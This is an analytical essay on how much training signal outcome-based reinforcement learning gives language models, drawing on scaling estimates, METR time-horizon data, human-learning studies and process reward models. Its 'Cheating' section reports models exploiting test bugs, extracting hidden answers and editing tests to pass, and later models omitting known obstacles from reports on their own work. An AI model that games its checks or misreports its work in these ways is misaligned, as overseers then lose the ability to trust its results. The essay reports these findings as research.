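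Ord has argued in another essay that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining. He estimated, partly from a chart that OpenAI published for o1, that a gain requiring ten times as much compute in pretraining requires about a thousand times as much in reinforcement learning. He linked this to the small amount of information in each episode.

A reader replied that the link does not follow. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as a + b log C. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same information, performance becomes

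a + b log(C / 10,000) = (a − b log 10,000) + b log C

The line moves down by a fixed amount, but its slope is still b, so each further tenfold increase in compute yields the same gain as before. Similarly, a constant handicap in Khatri's formula multiplies C_mid but does not change A or B. Low information per episode makes the slope shallower only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling during training.

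Ord accepted the correction and pointed out one way in which it does fall. By his reading of DeepSeek's chart, R1-Zero's average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, roughly one token per step. When length grows in proportion to steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute gives only ten times as many episodes, which would halve the slope. This penalty is smaller than the threefold one Ord had estimated, and developers can avoid it by limiting the length of answers, as Khatri's team did. The reader suggested two further causes: results carry less information as pass rates approach 100%, and models overfit when they see the same questions repeatedly. He guessed that the true penalty is a factor of 1.5 to 2, and expected it to shrink as developers spend more on new training problems.

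Cheng and colleagues offer a reason why Ord's straight line and Khatri's S-curve can both fit. In their model of strategy choice, the pass rate follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute under some conditions and a nearly straight line under others. They fitted such curves to the early part of their own runs, and the fits predicted later training reliably for some combinations of training data and test subject but poorly for others. A developer who can forecast progress on held-out maths problems therefore can't assume the same forecast will work for a different kind of task.

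## What deployed reasoning models and agents show

Commercial agents now work for hours at a time, and low information per episode should hurt training most on tasks of that length. In his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord expected the problem to grow as developers trained systems to work more independently. He cited Steve Newman's remark that a model learning to run month-long projects would progress slowly if it received only one bit of information a month.

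Ord gave no date by which progress should slow, and he knew that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Continued growth therefore doesn't refute his estimates. It does count against the stronger claim that long tasks provide too little signal for models to keep improving at them.

### Longer tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. The estimate was about an hour and a half for o3, the model in Ord's calculation, and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted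 cheating attempts as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

Growth in time horizons sped up somewhat, without a very large jump, while developers were spending more on reinforcement learning. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs would bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but horizons did not reach that length by then.

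*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the growth since o3, whose time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

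Models can get better at long tasks without training on tasks of the same length. If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing one of about 69 steps. Short training episodes that produced this gain in reliability could therefore let the model complete tasks five times as long at the same success rate, and they would use far fewer tokens per bit of information than the million-token episodes in Ord's estimate. Developers have not disclosed how much they rely on this.

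Benchmarks of this kind favour tasks with clear results, so success on real work is a useful check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The two gains were almost equal in percentage points, although one would expect a smaller gain on the longer tasks if they provided too little training signal. However, staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

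Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, 15 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Much of that gap could come from differences in how fast the people timed were, since Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers behind METR's figures. But he also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

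### Which part of training deserves the credit

None of these trends isolates the effect of outcome rewards, because a new model may also have better pretraining, more mid-training on recorded sessions, feedback on individual steps, or better software around it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 study that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, "driven by reasoning models". This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but a reasoning model's capabilities also depend on the other stages of its training.

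*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% time horizon of only about three minutes when they must answer without written reasoning, and that this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Growth is much faster when models can reason in writing and use tools, which suggests that most of the recent gain depends on written reasoning and tool use. Outcome rewards train these skills, but so does imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The two kinds of horizon were also measured on different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed.

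Reinforcement learning for commercial models often uses more than pass-or-fail checks. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) described how Alibaba trained Qwen 3. One stage used fewer than 4,000 questions, chosen to be as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. This kept the pass rate in the range where results carry information. A later stage covered more than 20 subjects. Fixed rules set some of the rewards, and other language models judged the rest. Alibaba did not publish the number of samples for that stage.

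Judges often score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Separate verdicts on the criteria can carry more than one bit, as can a list of which tests a program passed. More than 260 physicians helped write the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Laboratories also hire people with doctorates to write questions and rubrics for training. A lot of human knowledge therefore enters through the choice of questions and criteria, and a count of final results leaves out this knowledge.

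Even investigators with access to a laboratory's internal data have struggled to publish an explanation of its progress. METR examined Anthropic's development work from August to October 2026. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It roughly estimated that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That estimate does not identify which changes to training made the models better.

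METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

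METR also found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. The finding comes from people who saw far more than the public can, and it is weak evidence against a severe shortage of training signal. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement.

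### Deep where trained, narrow elsewhere

Ord reconciled his estimates with the success of reasoning models by suggesting that the shortage of information limits the range of tasks a model learns rather than how well it learns each one. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord predicted fewer such surprises as developers shifted to reinforcement learning, with large gains on the tasks they chose and small gains elsewhere.

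Karpathy's comparison of two OpenAI products fits this prediction. In an April 2026 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice assistant, which fumbles simple questions, with the company's paid coding agent, which can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He said that coding work of this kind had made "dramatic strides", partly because its rewards can be checked automatically. Two months earlier, he had written that coding agents basically started working only in December 2025.

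His other reason was that businesses pay more for these abilities, so most of an AI company's team works on improving them. If he is right, programming would have advanced faster than writing even if both had equally good rewards. Willison believes the voice assistant runs on a much older and weaker model. If so, the contrast with it exaggerates how uneven any one model is.

Results are also uneven within a single field, and checkable rewards don't fully explain the pattern. OpenAI found that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Engineers can test and time such code, so a lack of checkable results is unlikely to explain the low score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, gives 72%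 for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. Differences in task length and difficulty could account for some of this variation.

Models are more clearly weak at tasks that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests of the abilities that matter for AI research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other abilities kept improving exponentially, even with much longer tasks in the suite.

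However, there is some evidence of transfer. Dylan Patel and AJ report that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about details, although they say OpenAI had not trained it for that task. They also report that OpenAI's training on written safety rules carried over well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. In the controlled studies, training on maths sometimes improved planning too, but the effect varied between models.

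*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, calls such models "jagged" because they match experts at many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. Ord's prediction about results has held up fairly well, but his explanation is harder to confirm. A proper test would compare a large commercial model before and after reinforcement learning, on both trained and untrained tasks, and the public evidence doesn't include such a comparison.

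### Why a shortcut can beat a better method

Dwarkesh Patel offers a different explanation for why models that are world-class at programming competitions still leave foreseeable bugs and badly structured code throughout a project. He argues that outcome rewards can't distinguish an attempt that used a general method from one that matched the problem to a familiar recipe. Because the model often tries the recipe, training reinforces it until it dominates, and the general method becomes ever rarer.

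A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when the general method works better. Suppose a model has one adjustable preference for each strategy. On average, a policy gradient update changes each preference in proportion to the strategy's share of attempts times the difference between its success rate and the overall pass rate, which is 50.8% here.

| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate | Change in preference | Effect on share |
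|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar recipe | 80% | 60% | +0.074 | Rises |
| General method | 1% | 90% | +0.004 | Falls |
| Anything else | 19% | 10% | −0.078 | Falls |

The update raises the general method's weight, but it raises the recipe's much more, so the general method's share of attempts falls. If training continues with small steps, that share drops to about 0.3% before it starts to recover. Recovery starts because the recipe has by then displaced nearly everything else, so the update mostly compares the recipe's 60% success rate with the general method's 90%. But only about one in 20 groups of 16 attempts now contains the general method, so recovery is slow and a finite run may end first. Showing the model a few examples of the general method beforehand would help a great deal.

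Patel's programming example may have a simpler cause. If the tests check only whether code runs correctly today, careful and careless code get the same reward, so training doesn't favour careful code, however many bits the results carry. Longer tasks might fix this, because careless work in the first hour would cause failures in the fifth. Patel considered this but doubted it would be enough.

Users' complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, suggest that the problem persists. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback and describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one commentator's summary of early reactions, and it can't show which part of training is responsible.

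### Cheating

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. In the June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

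The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models at software and research tasks.

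One would expect models to cheat this way if training had similar loopholes, since an automatic check gives the same reward for stealing the answer as for finding it. However, METR's results don't prove that training was the cause, and METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat. Dylan Patel and AJ describe a similar earlier case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass. Anthropic greatly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 with better training environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring.

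These remedies improve what the reward measures, which is separate from how much information it carries. A detailed score from another model may contain many more bits than a unit test result and still reward the wrong thing. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work. A grader that relies on such a report would score the model higher for the omission.

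## What studies of human learning show about reflection

Karpathy's complaint is partly a claim about how people learn, which psychologists and neuroscientists can test. He says that people learn from an attempt by reviewing what went well and badly, and that they hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks.

### Reviewing with other people

For decades the US Army has held after-action reviews, also called debriefs, in which participants in an exercise discuss what happened, why, and what to change. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples containing 2,136 individuals or teams. On average, debriefs lasted 18 minutes and improved performance by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67).

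They describe this as a 25% improvement, and Muñoz (2022) repeats the figure, but it seems to be a gain of 25 percentile points, not necessarily a 25% rise in scores. At d = 0.67, the average debriefed participant outscores about 75% of the control group, while the average control participant outscores 50%. The other percentages in the paper fit the same conversion.

The estimate falls to 0.54 without three outliers. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared the same people or teams with and without a debrief, so ordinary practice may explain part of the gain. The estimate for samples with a separate control group was 0.72, or 0.52 without outliers, but many studies did not assign people to groups at random. Effects were larger when someone rated the performance (1.07) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.58).

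*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It found a somewhat larger effect than the earlier, smaller meta-analysis, d = 0.79, over a wider range of training measures. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) estimated the effect of workplace training in general at about 0.6. So debriefs, which are short, work about as well as other good training.

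These debriefs use more information than the private review that Karpathy describes. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded solitary reflection and required at least one outside source of information, such as an observer, a teammate or a video. The effect was 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, though only two small samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that objective performance records consistently helped, and that groups could lead their own reviews well when they had such records. A recording contains far more information than a final score, so we can't tell from debrief studies how much of the benefit comes from thinking and how much from the extra information.

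### Reviewing alone

Experiments on solitary reflection come closer to Karpathy's claim. *Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2023) reports ten experiments with 4,340 participants. In an early laboratory version, people solved timed number puzzles, and some then spent a few minutes writing about their strategies. Those who wrote did 18% better in a second round than those who had not reflected, according to Education Week (2014). In a field study, trainees who spent 15 minutes a day for ten days writing about what they had learned scored 23% higher on the final assessment. That study involved only 101 customer service agents, according to Cognician's *The powerful role of reflection in individual learning*.

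Reflection helped most early in learning, as long as people already had enough experience to reflect on. When given the choice, most participants in *Learning by Thinking* preferred more practice to reflection, which the paper describes as a mistake. People may therefore reflect less than Karpathy's description suggests.

One reason for caution about these results is that in 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies the misconduct. *Learning by Thinking* was not one of those papers, but replications by other teams would be more valuable than further experiments by the same team.

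Research on self-explanation offers independent support. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi and colleagues had 14 schoolchildren explain each line of a text about blood circulation as they read, while 10 others read it twice. The children who explained the text learned more. In *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 comparisons from 64 reports and found an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations.

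Self-explanation can help a learner without new information from outside. In explaining the text, the child uses only its contents and what they already knew, but connects much that a first reading leaves unused. Karpathy told Patel that he uses books this way, as prompts for generating his own material, whereas a model in pretraining just predicts the book's next token. Similarly, a learner who reviews a failed attempt may extract far more than one bit from it, because the attempt contains evidence about what went wrong.

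Researchers can't stop a control group from thinking about the task, so these studies measure the benefit of prompting people to reflect more than they otherwise would. That benefit is about half a standard deviation in the better evidence. These experiments don't show what share of ordinary human learning depends on review.

### When feedback and hindsight mislead

Richer feedback does not always help people. Kluger and DeNisi, in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Chance explains only some of these failures. If the true effect were always 0.41, sampling error would put about a tenth of the estimates below zero, given an average of 39 observations per comparison.

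Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback does harm when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A manager who tells an employee that she is below average tells her where she stands, but not what to do next. The problem persists in workplaces, and in a recent meta-analysis of 24 studies, Zyberaj describes the effectiveness of supervisors' feedback as inconsistent. Debriefs avoid some of this problem because, by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition, they concern specific events and are not appraisals.

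People also make a version of the error Karpathy finds in policy gradients, which credit everything that preceded a success. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and told participants everything the surgeon had known at the time. Participants rated the same decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. The outcome was a poor guide to the quality of the choice because it depended partly on luck.

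A policy gradient averages over many attempts, which partly protects it from luck, but a founder with one company has only one outcome to learn from. A careful review may only give her a more convincing story about a lucky decision. She can do better if she judges each decision by what she knew when she made it, but the outcome still swayed Baron and Hershey's participants even when they had the information available to the decision-maker.

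### Learning from reward

There is strong evidence that brains learn from a signal much like the one in reinforcement learning. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys that received fruit juice after a cue. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the cells fired at the cue instead, and if the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped when it was due. This pattern matches a reward prediction error, the difference between expected and received reward, which also drives temporal-difference learning.

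The signal affects human choices too. In *Dopamine-Dependent Prediction Errors Underpin Reward-Seeking Behaviour in Humans* (2006), Pessiglione and colleagues gave some volunteers a drug that increases dopamine and others a drug that blocks its effects. When choosing between symbols, those given the dopamine-increasing drug were more likely to pick the one with the higher chance of paying out.

These experiments show that people can learn from reward, but not whether they simply repeat rewarded choices or use the reward to plan. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to distinguish these possibilities (*Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, 2011). Participants first choose between options A and B. Option A usually leads to a red pair of symbols and occasionally to a blue pair, while B usually leads to the blue pair. They then choose one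 symbol from the pair they reach and may win money. Each symbol's chance of paying changes slowly over the session, so participants have to keep learning.

Suppose someone chooses A, happens to land on the blue pair, which is rare after A, and wins. A learner that reinforces whatever preceded a reward will choose A again. A planner who wants to return to the blue pair will choose B, because B leads there more often. A plain policy gradient would respond like the first learner, at least to that one episode. The 17 participants in the study behaved like a mixture of the reinforcing learner and the planner.

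A later study, *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020), found that participants relied almost entirely on model-based planning when they were given a clearer explanation of how the task worked. The earlier signs of habit may partly have come from people who misunderstood the task and planned using a wrong picture of it.

This result favours Karpathy, though less than it might seem, because the planner still needs the reward to learn which symbol leads to it. Using rewards together with a learned model of consequences is also reinforcement learning in Sutton's broader sense. These participants avoided only the crude form, which credits a choice merely because a reward followed it.

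### Learning before any reward

Animals also learn without reward, which Tolman called latent learning. Tolman and Honzik published the best-known experiment in 1930, following earlier work by Blodgett. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. The third group made many errors until then, but within a day or so made as few as the rats that had always found food. The rats in the third group had evidently learned the layout before there was any food and began to use it once there was.

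GRPO would have learned nothing from those first ten days, because every run earned the same reward. A model trained to predict what comes next, such as Sutton's transition model, could have learned from every turn in the maze.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found the same effect in language models. They first trained each model on its own unchecked answers, giving every token an advantage of 1, and then switched to ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 9.4% to 22.3% in the unrewarded stage and to 41.3% after GRPO, compared with 40.6% when GRPO was used throughout. Across six models, the two-stage method scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than GRPO alone.

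The parallel with the rats is weak, because the rats saw a maze, while the models had only questions and their own answers. As with the random rewards described earlier, the gains must come from parts of the method other than the plain policy gradient, such as clipping. Xiong and colleagues' proof assumes that the current model already favours the more useful tokens. Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 23% to 64% without any reward, which suggests that the model already had the ability to solve many of these problems and mainly changed how it answered.

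Brains also replay experience after it ends. As a rat moves through a maze, different cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, fire at different places. During rest and sleep, the same cells fire again in sequence, but much faster. In *Selective Suppression of Hippocampal Ripples Impairs Spatial Memory* (2009), Girardeau and colleagues gave rats brief electrical pulses after training to interrupt the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs. These rats learned more slowly than rats that received the pulses at other moments, so the bursts seem to contribute to learning.

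Replay may help people apply what they learn from one result to other situations. Liu, Mattar and colleagues recorded brain activity while participants learned which of several paths led to money (*Experience Replay Is Associated with Efficient Nonlocal Learning*, 2021). After a reward, the recordings showed signs of backward replay along other paths to which the result was also relevant, and this replay was associated with better learning about those paths.

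Karpathy suspected that something like this happens in sleep. But rats also replay experiences during sleep, so replay isn't deliberate review. Machine learning has long had a counterpart to replay. DeepMind's Atari programs stored past moves and trained on them repeatedly. GRPO mostly doesn't do this, and discards its episodes after one or a few updates.

### The founder's ten years

Patel's founder uses all these kinds of learning at once. The table compares them with a long GRPO episode that ends in one reward, with the usual masking of text the model did not write.

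| What she learns from | Example | What the policy gradient does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers ignore the feature she expected to sell | Leaves it in the model's context; the weights barely register it |
| Her own explanations | She works out why a launch failed | Reinforces the written explanation if the episode succeeds, whether or not it is right |
| Other people | An investor describes a similar company's mistake | Treats the advice like any other observation |
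| Intermediate results | A fifth of her sales calls end in a sale | Ignores them, unless a developer scores them |
| The final result | The company survives or fails | Uses it to set the direction and size of the whole update |

She could not have learned much from the final result. If one company in ten succeeds, the result carries an average of 0.47 bits. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. That comes to about 117 million words over ten years of 16-hour days, so the result provides about 0.004 bits per million words. Even the agent in Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative could receive more, up to one bit per million tokens it wrote.

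Her intermediate results are much more informative. If she makes 500 sales calls and a fifth of them succeed, the results carry about 360 bits. These are ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, and a developer could train a model on sales calls as separate episodes. Patel's example therefore exaggerates the contrast by treating ten years as one episode. Still, she learns what to change when a prospect says that the product costs too much for a team of five, and she couldn't learn that from the lost sale alone.

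A founder learns most of what she knows from other people. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, writes that nobody invents the language they speak or the legal system they use, and he considers this kind of learning closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning from scratch. Language models have an equivalent in pretraining, which includes many accounts of failed companies. They differ from the founder after pretraining, because training on the final result does little to make a model remember an investor's advice in the next episode.

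It is also easy to overestimate how much founders learn. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, examines founders with venture capital backing and defines success as taking a company public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, while those who had failed before had about a 20% chance, hardly better than first-time founders. If years of rich experience taught people how to build a company, founders who had failed should do clearly better than beginners. They may have been less able to begin with, or may have found it harder to attract staff and money, which could hide what they learned. But this measure gives little evidence of the wisdom that Patel takes for granted.

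### Do people use reinforcement learning to think?

Karpathy's claim is right about the procedure he described. No study here suggests that people strengthen every thought that preceded a success by the same amount. Even the dopamine signal marks particular moments when expectations change. People also learn from observation and explanation without reward, and when they understand a task, they mostly plan.

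People also learn from reward in tasks that require no physical skill, such as choosing between symbols in the experiments above, so the broader claim that they reserve reward learning for motor skills is too strong. In *SSL* (2006), Rieskamp and Otto gave participants a task closer to intellectual work, judging which of two companies was more creditworthy. With feedback on their answers, participants gradually moved towards whichever way of weighing the evidence worked best, and a model in which rewards strengthen whole strategies predicted their choices well. This resembles the account in which outcome rewards mainly change how often a language model uses strategies it already has. However, because there were only two companies to choose from, the feedback always revealed the right answer, whereas finding out that a proof failed does not reveal a correct one.

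Patel suggests that the two kinds of learning may work together, with reward acting as an outer loop that encourages some other learning system to extract as much as it can from the environment. On that view, a founder's wish to succeed makes her pay attention to her customers, and what she learns comes from them. This fits Tolman's rats, which used their knowledge of the maze once food gave them a reason to. The studies show that an animal can learn from reward without the reward supplying most of the information, but they don't show that the brain is organised as Patel suggests.

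Comparisons of how much practice people and models need are harder to interpret. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a person has encountered about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the gap close to a million-fold, though by his figures it could be as small as about 50,000-fold. Models see most of that text in pretraining, so the gap is evidence that they learn inefficiently even from plentiful feedback, but it is only weak evidence about outcome rewards in particular.

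Prior knowledge accounts for some of the human advantage. Dubey and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), redrew a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with about 2 minutes for the original. Adults who solve a new problem in one or two attempts are also drawing on years of earlier learning, and some of their ability may be innate. Karpathy cites the zebra, which runs within minutes of birth, as evidence that evolution builds in a great deal of ability.

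Patel replies that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model's weights. He adds that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill. This comparison is better because both learners start with broad knowledge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, since the person and the model differ in what they know, how they store it and what feedback they get. A direct test would give the same model the same attempts, with and without a review, and measure what it retains.

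## Trials of feedback on individual steps

The simplest way to review an attempt is to mark each step as good or bad. These marks are called process feedback, and a model trained to produce them is called a process reward model. They could address two of Karpathy's complaints, because they supply more than one bit per attempt and show where the attempt went wrong. So far, they have worked better for picking out good solutions than for training models to write them.

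### Where the scores come from

People can mark the steps by hand. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a model's solution next to a reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Even on grade-school problems, the team discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous.

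Marking the first mistake in a solution gives more information than marking only the final result, but not vastly more. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps or absent, which makes 11 possibilities, or at most 3.5 bits.

A cheaper method estimates how much a step changes the chance of success. A model finishes the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If 6 of 8 continuations from before the step succeed and 2 of 8 from after it do, the estimated chance falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step scores −0.5. With so few continuations, the score has a standard error of about 0.22. This step is probably harmful, but a harmless one could easily score −0.2 by chance. *PRO-Step* (2026) names OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, both from 2024, as projects that trained process reward models on automatic estimates instead of human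 labels.

Each continuation ends in an ordinary pass-or-fail check, so the extra information comes from extra attempts. Eight continuations from each of 20 points in a solution make 160. If they average half the length of a full solution, generating them takes as much compute as 80 full attempts. The score also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A wrong step scores close to zero if the model nearly always corrects it, and a correct step scores below zero if it leads to algebra that the model often gets wrong.

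Another language model can also judge each step directly, often with a rubric. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step is good if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful. A step in the wrong direction can still be good if it was logical to try, while a correct but redundant step is only "OK". Some judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. A judge can draw on everything it learned in pretraining, which is far more information than a final result contains, but its verdicts may be wrong. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse on them than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

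For agents, the natural unit is a turn. *Self-Credit* (2026) defines a turn as a step in which the model reasons, takes an action such as calling a tool, and receives an observation. Developers can score turns in any of the ways above, and sometimes they can also inspect what the agent has changed.

### Choosing solutions and training on scores

A developer can use step scores to choose the best of many solutions without changing the model's weights, or to train the model. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried both on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model.

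They first compared two ways of training without any reward model. One copy of the model imitated full written solutions, which they count as process feedback because the solutions cover every step. Another had five worked examples in its prompt and learned only from whether its final answers were right. When each gave its most common answer out of 96, the first was wrong on 22.3% of problems and the second on 23.5%.

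Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 11.4% of those from the model trained by imitation and 19.8% of those from the model trained on final answers. One solution contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number. These estimates are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed.

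The team then trained two reward models. One learned from the final results of 96 attempts per problem. The other started from the first one's weights and learned from human step labels on 1,560 solutions. The table shows the share of problems with a wrong final answer, for models that were all first trained to imitate written solutions.

| Further training | Single answer | Most common of 96 | Chosen from 96 with a reward model |
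|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| On final answers | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| On scores from the outcome-trained reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| On scores from the step-trained reward model | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

Most of the improvement came from using a reward model to choose among candidate solutions. With no further training, this cut the error rate to 14.1%, compared with 22.3% for a simple vote. Training on step scores improved single answers only slightly more than training on final answers did, and less than training on scores from the outcome-trained reward model. Both methods generated roughly the same amount of text, because 96 candidates for every step add up to about as much as 96 full solutions. The runs lasted only five rounds of generating solutions, selecting some and imitating them, so they can't show what happens in long training.

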